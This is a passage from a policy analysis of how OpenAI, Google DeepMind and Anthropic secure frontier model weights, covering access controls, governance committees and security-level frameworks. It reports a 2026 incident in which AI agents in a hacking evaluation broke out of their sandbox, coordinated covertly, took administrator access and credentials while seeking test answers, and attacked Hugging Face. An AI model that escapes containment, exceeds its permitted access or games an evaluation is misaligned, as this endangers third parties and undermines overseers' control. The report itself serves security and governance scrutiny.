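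The same measure covers the other customers, or tenants, of a shared cloud. An attacker who breaks into one tenant's machines should not be able to reach another tenant's weights. The cloud provider's engineers and technicians should not have access to the weights either, even if someone bribes them or steals their passwords. Anthropic's proposals do not address this.

OpenAI listed familiar precautions for securing data-centre buildings, such as fortification, constant monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on carrying data-storage devices in or out. It also wanted research into less familiar ones, such as remote "kill switches" that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. These would help only if triggered before an intruder finished copying the model weights. A saboteur might also use them, a risk OpenAI did not discuss.

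The fourth measure is auditing. OpenAI expected existing security certifications to still apply and new ones to be written for AI. It described audits of infrastructure suppliers, meant to assure developers that their intellectual property was safe on that infrastructure. The measure does not settle whether outsiders should also audit the developers.

Fifth, OpenAI proposed using AI for defence. Security teams collect more records of activity on their networks than people can read, and OpenAI reported that it already used its own models to analyse them. Sixth, it proposed research, including attempts to defeat the other five measures. OpenAI assumed that any single control would sometimes fail and wanted the controls to overlap, so that one failure would not expose the weights.

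Most of these protections depend on other companies. OpenAI then rented its research machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it could not buy security features that chipmakers had not yet built. It could only ask for better GPUs and stricter cloud isolation, and fund some research. It did not ask for a law requiring these protections, although Amodei had asked for one requiring security standards the year before.

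### The controls OpenAI described in June 2024

A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described how the company was already protecting the supercomputers on which it develops its models. OpenAI considered unreleased weights the most important asset to protect on those machines.

The central control is a program called AccessManager. When a researcher requests access to a protected resource, the program sends the request to the approvers that company policy specifies. The permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person, which is close to the two-party control Anthropic had recommended. Engineers' changes to the infrastructure code also require multiple approvals.

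OpenAI had also built GPT-4 into AccessManager. Employees often ask for broader access than they need because they don't know which narrower permission would be enough. The model suggests one, but it can be wrong, so people still review the request.

A second control limits outgoing traffic. By default, machines in the research environment cannot send data to the internet, and OpenAI allows connections only to a short list of destinations. A thief who reached the weights would still need a way to send them out. However, OpenAI did not mention a limit on how much data could go to the approved destinations. At 100 megabytes per second, a terabyte would leave in under three hours. If an attacker could take over an account at one of those destinations, the defence would depend on someone noticing the transfer. OpenAI said it had tools to detect intrusions but deliberately withheld the details.

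An internal team and an outside consultancy tested OpenAI's defences, but the company did not name the consultancy or publish any results. OpenAI writes that its protections for weights "may include" the measures it lists, and it allows exceptions when research needs them, with other safeguards to compensate. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a laboratory, but an outsider cannot tell from the post whether every copy of the weights had every protection.

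The June controls would make it much harder to steal weights with one employee's password. They would do less against an attacker who controlled a machine while it was using the weights, or against a dishonest engineer at Azure. Confidential computing on GPUs addresses both cases, but OpenAI listed it only as future work. The June post also leaves out the servers that run ChatGPT, although OpenAI had named them as a separate target in May. OpenAI tightened its internal rules again in 2025.

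### Altman on theft and foreign data centres

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a contest between democratic and authoritarian governments and called for a coalition led by the United States. Security came first among the four steps that Ma (2024) picked out in Fortune's *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, ahead of building more data centres. Altman wanted to stop hackers from stealing "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data", so that the coalition would keep its lead. He wanted companies to develop the defences in partnership with the government, but did not propose making them compulsory.

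Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied to Altman's op-ed the same day. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), he agreed that cybersecurity needed to improve but thought the op-ed did not address the full problem.

Altman also wanted open-source models to be readily available in coalition countries. A developer can consistently protect its best model and release a weaker one, but someone has to decide which models are too valuable or dangerous to release, and Altman did not say which he would withhold.

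OpenAI's statements in early 2025 were mostly about its own security efforts. In a progress report for the February AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) cited "significant investments" in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for its weights, without giving a figure. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), an update OpenAI published the next month, gives more checkable details. OpenAI raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, and hired the firm SpecterOps to run ongoing simulated attacks on its office networks, cloud systems and customer-facing systems. It had also detected a phishing campaign targeting its employees, and it shared what it learned about attackers' methods with other AI labs.

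The grant programme that OpenAI had promoted in May 2024 had by then funded 28 projects from more than a thousand applications. OpenAI mentioned work on attacks that slip instructions into a model's input, secure code and automated defence, but not the GPU research it had called for. It also promised "hardware-backed security" for Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre project, without explaining the phrase, which could mean confidential computing or simply a physical key for logging in.

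Altman's written evidence to a Senate committee on 8 May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), promoted Stargate and a new programme, OpenAI for Countries, which would help foreign governments build data centres in return for investment in Stargate. It did not mention theft. At the hearing, Altman said he wanted companies to create their models in the United States and run them for users in data centres around the world.

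This keeps the training process and much of the know-how at home, but the weights still go abroad because a data centre that answers requests needs a complete copy of the model.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked Altman in writing whether voluntary cybersecurity standards for large models, and for the infrastructure that trains them, would help establish trust. His answer, printed in *Senate Hearing 119-143*, lists OpenAI's own practices, several of them in the words of the March post, without saying yes or no. Senator Maria Cantwell recalled that Altman had called standards from NIST, the US standards institute, unnecessary but possibly helpful. Asked which standards he would like, Altman named methods for evaluating models, agreement between countries' risk frameworks, and rules for AI agents, but not the protection of weights.

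OpenAI addressed the foreign data centres that month in a short paper, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*. The company promised layers of protection that would grow with its models' abilities, including hardware-backed security and strong encryption. It said nobody would gain access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It also said it would assess the risks before each deployment, since some models might be too dangerous for certain locations.

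A data centre abroad is close to the case of a hostile operator, because OpenAI can decide who gets a login but the host government has authority over the building and most of the people in it. Confidential computing would keep those people from reading the weights with ordinary administrative tools, but it offers much less protection against a state that has time to take the machines apart. OpenAI's safest promise is therefore probably to assess a model before sending it abroad and keep it at home if the risk is too high. OpenAI does not say in the paper what level of risk would be too high, or who outside the company would review the decision.

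## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the former NSA director

A few board members, who form OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, have formal authority to question a decision like that. The board created the committee in May 2024 and sixteen days later appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications for the US government and helps protect government networks. The two moves changed who oversaw OpenAI's security, but it is harder to establish whether they changed how well the company protected its model weights.

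### The first committee

That May, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the company. They had led Superalignment, a team that studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. The committee would advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had recently started training its next frontier model, so the review and the training would overlap.

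Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, the company it was reviewing. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five members were employees, including Matt Knight, the head of security. OpenAI had named Taylor as chair, though some press reports, including one by Peters in The Verge, described Altman as the committee's leader. Although Altman was not the chair, his membership was a weakness because he was helping to judge safeguards that he was responsible for as chief executive.

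OpenAI also planned to consult two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security, so OpenAI had some government expertise before Nakasone arrived.

### Two readings of Nakasone's appointment

Nakasone led the NSA from 2018 until February 2024 and also commanded US Cyber Command, which attacks and defends computer networks for the military. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment on 13 June and linked it to the security of its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". The company also expected him to advise on using AI to defend hospitals, schools and banks, which would be a public service and possibly a source of business.

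On a favourable reading, OpenAI appointed Nakasone because it needed someone who understood state attackers. Most top-tier state attacks probably stay secret, so a company that learns only from published cases will underestimate them. Nakasone had inside experience of such operations as both an attacker and a defender. OpenAI had also suffered an intrusion in 2023.

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, considered the appointment a betrayal of OpenAI's users. He believed there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a company's board. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote on X the day after the announcement (Roytburg, 2024).

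People tell ChatGPT about their health, their legal problems and their employers' plans, and an intelligence agency could want those records. Peters noted that shortly before leaving the NSA, Nakasone had argued in an op-ed for renewing Section 702, under which US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad and can compel American companies to help. Congress renewed the law in April 2024.

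Section 702 also weakens Snowden's inference. A company covered by the law has to comply whoever its directors are, so an agency can get data without an ally on the board. A friendly director could still matter when the company has a choice, such as whether to fight a request in court or volunteer information. OpenAI's announcement set no limits on Nakasone's dealings with his former agency or on his access to customer data. The company could easily have stated such limits, which would have answered part of the objection.

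### The September review

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee on 8 August (OpenAI, 2024). On 16 September, OpenAI published the outcome of the review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would become an independent body of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members.

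Company leaders would brief the new committee on the safety tests of each major model, and the committee and the full board could together delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The Verge compared the committee to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overrule some of Meta's decisions about what users may post. But all four members of OpenAI's committee were also directors of OpenAI, whereas no Meta directors sit on the Oversight Board.

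The power to delay a release gives only limited protection against theft. The weights exist from the start of training, so a spy can steal them months before release. A delay does reduce the number of places to attack, because it keeps the weights off the many servers that handle public requests. But to protect an unreleased model, the committee would have to influence how staff store and use it during development. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of those processes but did not say whether it could order changes.

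The security recommendations were brief. OpenAI said it was pursuing more internal separation of information, so that a person working on one project could see less of the others. That limits what a spy gains from a single employee or stolen account. It also planned to hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams. Without night staff, a thief could finish copying model weights before the day shift arrives. OpenAI promised to keep investing in the security of its research and product systems.

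The review had also found room for more cooperation across the industry. OpenAI was "carefully evaluating" a centre where AI companies could share information about threats, but did not commit to building one. The idea later became part of the debate over government policy.

These measures are sensible, but an outsider could hardly tell whether OpenAI had carried them out. The company gave no deadlines or staff numbers, and its section on security does not mention model weights or how many employees could access them.

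### What a former NSA director can change

As a director, Nakasone influences weight protection mostly through questions, budgets and appointments; he does not write access rules or watch for intruders. For example, the head of security might want to halve the number of people who can copy the weights, while the research teams object that this would slow them down. If the dispute reaches the board, a director who knows how foreign intelligence services recruit insiders can argue for the cut with more authority than a software executive or a lawyer. Such a director may also know whom to call in Washington when the company finds an intruder it cannot identify.

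Nakasone's experience has limits too. Much of what he learned at the NSA is presumably classified, so he cannot freely share it with OpenAI's engineers. He also could not supply the hardware protections that OpenAI had described as still immature a month before he joined. And he has had only one seat on a committee of part-time directors.

No public document connects Nakasone to a particular change in how OpenAI protects its weights. In early June 2024, before his appointment, OpenAI had already described its rule that more than one person must approve access to stored weights, so that rule cannot be his work. He may have influenced later measures, such as the larger rewards for reporting security flaws in 2025, but the company has not said so. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, which is understandable because it hears about security weaknesses. With few public results to judge,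 the argument for his expertise rests almost entirely on what he probably knows.

### What California and Delaware required

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit business. In 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed in October not to object, on conditions that gave the Safety and Security Committee a large role.

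The committee stays with the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair may attend all of the for-profit company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

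The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) may matter more for protecting weights. It calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including both the development and release of models. The committee could block a training run from starting until the company had better protection for the resulting weights if this right is read broadly, but could only approve launches if it is read narrowly. OpenAI had not published the contract's wording by September 2026, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

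Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). California's agreement traces that authority to a board decision of 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. But until October 2025 the board could have reduced the committee's powers without telling anyone. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before any material change, and a court in San Francisco would hear disputes over the agreement.

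The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, provided it could hire staff. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper.

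### Delays, a break-out and a stronger model

When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer. But Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, where he said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. At other times, its requests for more data had also held up a model. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

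This answers part of Weissman's criticism, because the committee did slow the business down. But the published testimony does not name the models or give the dates or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether weight security was ever a factor.

A failure in the summer of 2026 tested the 2024 recommendations. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using AI agents that were supposed to have no general access to the internet and no contact with one another. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face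 breach* (2026).

So OpenAI had people on duty, as the committee had wanted, and they saw the warning but misjudged what it meant. More night staff would probably not have helped unless the company had also told them which signs required them to stop a test.

The separation inside OpenAI's network also failed. According to Not For Private Gain, agents gained administrator access to internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and OpenAI (2026) did not report that they had copied any weights, but a spy with the same access could have used it to look for weights. This is a poor result for a company that had promised better internal separation two years earlier, though it would be unfair to blame Nakasone personally.

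After the attack, OpenAI put its investigation under the committee's oversight and regularly briefed the committee on new infrastructure restrictions, which OpenAI accepted would slow research. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

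In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "critical" level.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. By then, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it had isolated its development systems more strictly and begun encrypting checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. The overview does not mention the committee, and the timing suggests that Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face attack are more likely to have prompted these measures, although a former NSA director might be expected to demand them.

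### New members and a dispute over openness

In June 2026 Kolter was still chair, and D'Angelo and Nakasone were still members, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Paul Christiano joined them in September. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He kept his government post as an adviser, but the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, said that in that post he would stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

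Christiano is the second director, after Kolter, to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit company's. Delaware had required OpenAI to have two such directors within a year. OpenAI's *Our structure* had described every other director as serving on both boards, so most of the people overseeing the company for the nonprofit were also helping to run it.

Christiano's main worry differs from Nakasone's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and did not discuss theft. The two problems overlap, however, because limits on network access and outgoing traffic can stop a thief from taking a model and can also stop the model from copying itself out. Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify, but the committee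 has so far given them little to verify.

In October, a letter from three former employees exposed a difficulty with restricting information. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them. They addressed the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In it, they denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's rules for working with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to set out those rules clearly and to keep its promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company.

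Restricting what employees can see and share makes spying harder, but it can also keep a safety researcher from showing a problem to an outside expert. A committee responsible for both safety and security has to decide how strict the restrictions should be, and OpenAI's 2024 recommendation to separate information more strictly included no explanation of how the committee would decide.

### Similar appointments

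Anthropic has also given a national security specialist a role in its governance. In June 2025 Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board. Like Nakasone's appointment, this brought Washington experience into a frontier developer. It is less directly relevant to preventing theft, because Fontaine's background is in foreign policy rather than intelligence operations and the trust does not supervise security.

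OpenAI made another such hire in November 2026, when Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, became its senior counselor for national security modernization, an advisory role rather than a directorship. OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security and help the company's teams understand what security institutions need, so the job appears to be mostly outward-facing.

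His hiring and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon give some support to one part of Snowden's suspicion, that the company is close to the security establishment. Neither is evidence that an agency has read users' conversations. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract before the company signed it.

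## Google's case for shared frameworks and graded protection

Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that frontier models need stronger protection than ordinary software, while Google took a more gradual approach. In June 2023, before either company had published its proposals, Google released a general security framework for any organisation that uses AI. In May 2024 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added a policy for Google's most capable models, under which the weights should be better protected as models become more dangerous. Google has also argued that strong security at one company does limited good unless other developers match it.

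### The Secure AI Framework

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) applies to AI the practices Google had developed for ordinary software, such as reviewing, testing and controlling its supply chain. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a short guide to using it, covers six elements:

1. **Foundations.** An organisation checks which of its existing security controls cover its AI systems, fills the gaps, and keeps track of its code and training data.
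2. **Detection and response.** It learns which attacks threaten its AI systems and plans how to respond to them.
3. **Automated defences.** It uses AI to speed up security work, but leaves important decisions to people.
4. **Consistent controls.** It avoids a patchwork of overlapping tools and rules.
5. **Adaptation.** It has ethical hackers attack its systems and uses the results to improve its defences.
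6. **Business context.** It lists its AI models and protects them according to their use, so a model that helps with medical decisions gets more protection than one used for marketing.

Google wrote the guide for a broad audience, including companies considering AI for the first time and those using a model someone else trained. It says little about theft. Google notes that a company may need encryption to keep its models and data from being stolen or altered, but it gives at least as much space to poisoned training data, privacy violations and offensive output. A frontier developer that followed all six elements would still have to decide for itself how many employees may copy its weights.

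SAIF led to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that Google and other companies launched in July 2024. OASIS, a standards organisation, hosts it. The founding members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, so the main developers campaigning for lab security had a common place to work on it. The coalition's first projects dealt with securing the software supply chain for AI, preparing security teams, and managing AI security risks. The supply-chain work overlaps with Anthropic's 2023 proposal for a chain of custody. The coalition publishes guidance and tools, but members don't have to use them or commit to any level of protection for their model weights.

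### How a dangerous ability triggers protection

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy for Google's own models, deals with theft more directly. It centers on critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

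Google then tests its models for signs that they are approaching the critical level. It sets an alert threshold below that level, which should give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In version 1.0, published on 17 May 2024, Google aimed to repeat the tests after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with model size, data and better algorithms.

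A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a response plan with two kinds of safeguard. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, make it harder for users to misuse the model. Security measures prevent exfiltration, the copying of weights out of Google's systems. Someone who stole the weights could remove the deployment measures.

Version 1.0 had its own five security levels, which Google compared with the interim version of RAND's scale.

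| Google's level in version 1.0 | Main protection | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard industry practice, such as multi-factor login | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, and a record of each model's origin that is hard to forge | Level 3 |
| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can open the weights alone, unless a business need justifies an exception | Levels 3 to 4 |
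| 3 | Developers can reach models only from hardened workstations with extra logging | Level 4 |
| 4 | People generally cannot open the weights at all, and confidential computing protects them in use | Level 5 |

Google was unusually well placed to build the top level of protection because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. It listed confidential computing on TPUs among the measures, while OpenAI had to ask chipmakers for that feature. Google also proposed dedicated hardware for training and serving its most valuable models.

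However, Google had not yet decided which dangerous abilities called for which level of protection. Version 1.0 listed possible protections and thresholds separately, and Google promised to connect them later.

### Biological weapons, from version 1.0 to 3.1

Google rewrote its threshold for help with biological weapons in versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.1 left the threshold unchanged but recommended stronger protection. Version 1.0 had two such thresholds, neither of which had a security level. A model would reach one if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and the other if it could help someone with a PhD or more develop a new one.

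Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. For such models, Google recommended protection in line with RAND's SL2, the level meant to stop professionals looking for easy targets. It accepted that a leak could be highly damaging, but argued that attackers with few resources were unlikely to be skilled at stealing models.

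That reasoning assumes that whoever steals the weights would also be the one to build a weapon. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or a disgruntled employee could post them online, giving the model to people who could never have broken into Google.

In September, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the threshold to attackers with moderate resources and tied it to the additional harm Google would expect in specific scenarios, rather than to technical help alone. It still recommended SL2. Version 3.1 (2026), published in April, raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+", a level that Google defined itself. It also added a lower threshold for CBRN help that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm, so that Google would start assessing and reducing the risk sooner.

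The recommendations for Google's other thresholds developed as follows.

| What the model can do | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | No level set; biological only | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | No level set | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | Not covered | Not covered | SL2 | SL2+ |
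| Greatly speed up AI research | No level set | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | No level set | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

From version 2.0 on, Google used RAND's levels but committed only to their goals, not to the measures RAND listed for each. RAND had warned that its measures were not a complete standard. Committing only to goals gives Google's engineers useful freedom, but it means an outsider cannot check the company against a list.

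### What the levels leave exposed

SL2+ adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google's examples include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, a round-the-clock incident response team, and simulated attacks by skilled adversaries. Google had reason to worry about insiders, since one of its own engineers had stolen AI secrets. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, writing as frontierrisk, welcomed the stricter standard. Google did little to publicize it, and the April 2026 note in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) mentions the new lower thresholds but not the higher security level.

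These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, yet Google did not recommend SL3. Part of the difference is that Google lists measures to prevent unilateral access, the ability of one person to reach the weights alone, only from SL3 upwards. A model that could help with a chemical attack would therefore not automatically require two-party control, which Anthropic had recommended in 2023 for all systems used with frontier models. Google notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, drafted an example policy that requires a hypothetical developer's security to meet at least the goals of SL3. The example draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and METR (2025) cautions that it is not necessarily the policy the organisation considers best.

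Google acknowledged that well-resourced states might want a model capable of aiding cyberattacks. It still recommended a security level not designed to stop them, arguing that defenders could use AI too and that stricter security would slow innovation. Google published no figures to support its judgement about this trade-off.

Google reserved the highest levels for models that speed up or automate AI research, since a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones. It recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up research, because it expected much of the gain to come from a whole system of models and working methods, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights. It recommended SL4 for models that fully automate research, and warned that theft "could be catastrophic" if nobody could defend against the more powerful models that resulted.

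No version of Google's framework since 1.0 has recommended SL5, the level meant to defend against states' top-priority operations, for any capability. A model that could replace a team of AI researchers would probably be a target of such operations. Google may have left SL5 out because RAND had judged it unachievable at the time. If so, the SL4 recommendation reflects what Google thinks is practical rather than what the threat requires.

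### Which promises became firmer

Version 3.0 made security an explicit condition for developing a model further, not just for releasing it. Google introduced the conditions with the words "for example", and deleted them in version 3.1. It also extended the policy to unauthorised changes to the weights, so the policy covers sabotage as well as theft.

Other commitments became weaker. Under version 1.0, if protections were not ready in time, Google would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise tests, so that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. Google wrote in version 2.0 only that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one, though a pause would follow if Google judged a model's risk unacceptable. Google wrote in version 3.1 that it may decide on specific measures when a model reaches the threshold.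 If those measures take months to build, the weights will be underprotected in the meantime.

The thresholds for AI research have become less exact too. Version 1.0 of Google's framework gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a large speed-up, and version 2.0 gave doubling the overall 2020–2024 pace. Since version 3.0, the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number.

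Version 3.0 also widened an exception, which may matter more than any of these changes. Under version 2.0, Google could lower the recommended security for a model no more capable than widely available ones, provided those had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 dropped this condition, so Google could lower security if comparable public models had weaker security. Google could also accept its own security as adequate if it matched what others applied to similar models, or publish the weights if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

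The later versions are also less clear about who makes these decisions. They name no internal councils, whereas version 2.0 named three that could review a response plan. As frontierrisk pointed out, the governance section in version 3.1 does not identify who can block a release or explain what happens when teams disagree.

### Does one company's security help if others don't follow?

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the protection of model weights a "collective-action problem". If several companies have models with the same dangerous ability, a thief needs to steal only one, so heavy spending by Google alone could leave the public almost as exposed as before. Google therefore wanted all frontier developers to strengthen security together and work faster towards common industry standards.

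To test the argument, suppose Google and two other companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. If Google improves its security, its chance falls to 2%.

| Situation | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None of the three improves | 49% |
| Only Google improves | 37% |
| The other two improve, but Google does not | 23% |
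| All three improve | 6% |

Google is right that acting alone leaves most of the risk in place, but its improvement still cuts the risk by about 12 percentage points. That is roughly two-thirds of the 17-point cut it would achieve if other developers had already improved. In version 3.1, Google still describes its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them, which is too pessimistic for this case.

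The argument is stronger if attackers move on to an easier target when Google keeps them out. It is strongest when another company has published the weights of an equally capable model, because securing Google's model then does almost nothing to keep the capability from criminals, though Google would still have commercial reasons to protect its weights.

This argument is much weaker for a model that nobody else can match. In the example, if Google were the only company with the dangerous ability, its improvement would cut the total risk from 20% to 2%, however careless its competitors were. Companies sometimes have such a lead, if only for a few months. In September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The next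 month, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a newer model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. If either model could do something dangerous that no other could, rivals' weaker security would be no reason to relax Google's.

The argument can also excuse delay. In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the policy "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. If every company took that position, they could all wait for one another indefinitely. Google also noted that the necessary security would take time to build, so a company that waits for an agreement may not be ready when its model crosses the threshold.

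Google removed that sentence in version 3.0, but the new exception for matching other companies' security has a similar effect. Three companies with equally poor protection could each call it adequate by pointing to the other two. Google does not say whether it would compare itself with the most careful competitor or the least careful one. It also still qualifies its SL4 recommendation by saying that the whole field must adopt it.

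Google's competitors have at least promised in writing to secure their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and lists the security of model weights as a common component. These promises vary in strength, but they make it harder for Google to argue that it would be acting alone.

### What Google has disclosed

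Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a new model. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). The model was also the first to reach Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks.

That August, Google was more open about a stronger version, writing in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons. It added safeguards against misuse and stated that its security was already in line with SL2, as its policy recommended. Google deserves some credit for having that protection in place before it knew whether the model required it, but SL2 is modest protection for a model that might help someone cause mass casualties.

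Three months later Google reported that further analysis had cleared Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the newer model had not reached any critical level either, though it reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Its security section lists access controls, physical security, simulated attacks and other familiar measures, but gives no RAND level and does not mention an outside check of Google's defences. Google's policy recommends a level only for models that reach a critical threshold, so Google had not broken it, but readers could no longer tell how well the company thought its weights were protected.

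The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process. Based on that finding, Argon would not trigger the recommendation for SL3, and Google would not yet have had to show it can meet the higher levels in its policy.

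## What developers asked of Washington in 2025

In February 2025 the US government asked the public what it should do about AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all answered in March, within a week of one another. They had the same audience and page limit, so it is easier to compare how much each cared about security and what it wanted done.

### The request for comments

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House science office, invited ideas for a plan to strengthen American dominance in AI. President Trump had ordered the plan two weeks earlier. Responses were due by 15 March, and the suggested topics included chips, export controls and "security against AI model attacks".

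The notice also said the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. On his first day in office, Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for developers of powerful models to report how they protected their weights. A company that proposed a new security mandate would have been asking the administration for more than the reporting requirement it had just cancelled.

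Each organisation could send up to 15 pages and had to certify that its response contained nothing confidential, so no company could describe an actual weakness or break-in. The government published 10,068 responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, a web page from NITRD, the federal office that collected them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the responses with a language model and read 45 of them closely. They found that technology companies rarely argued for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception.

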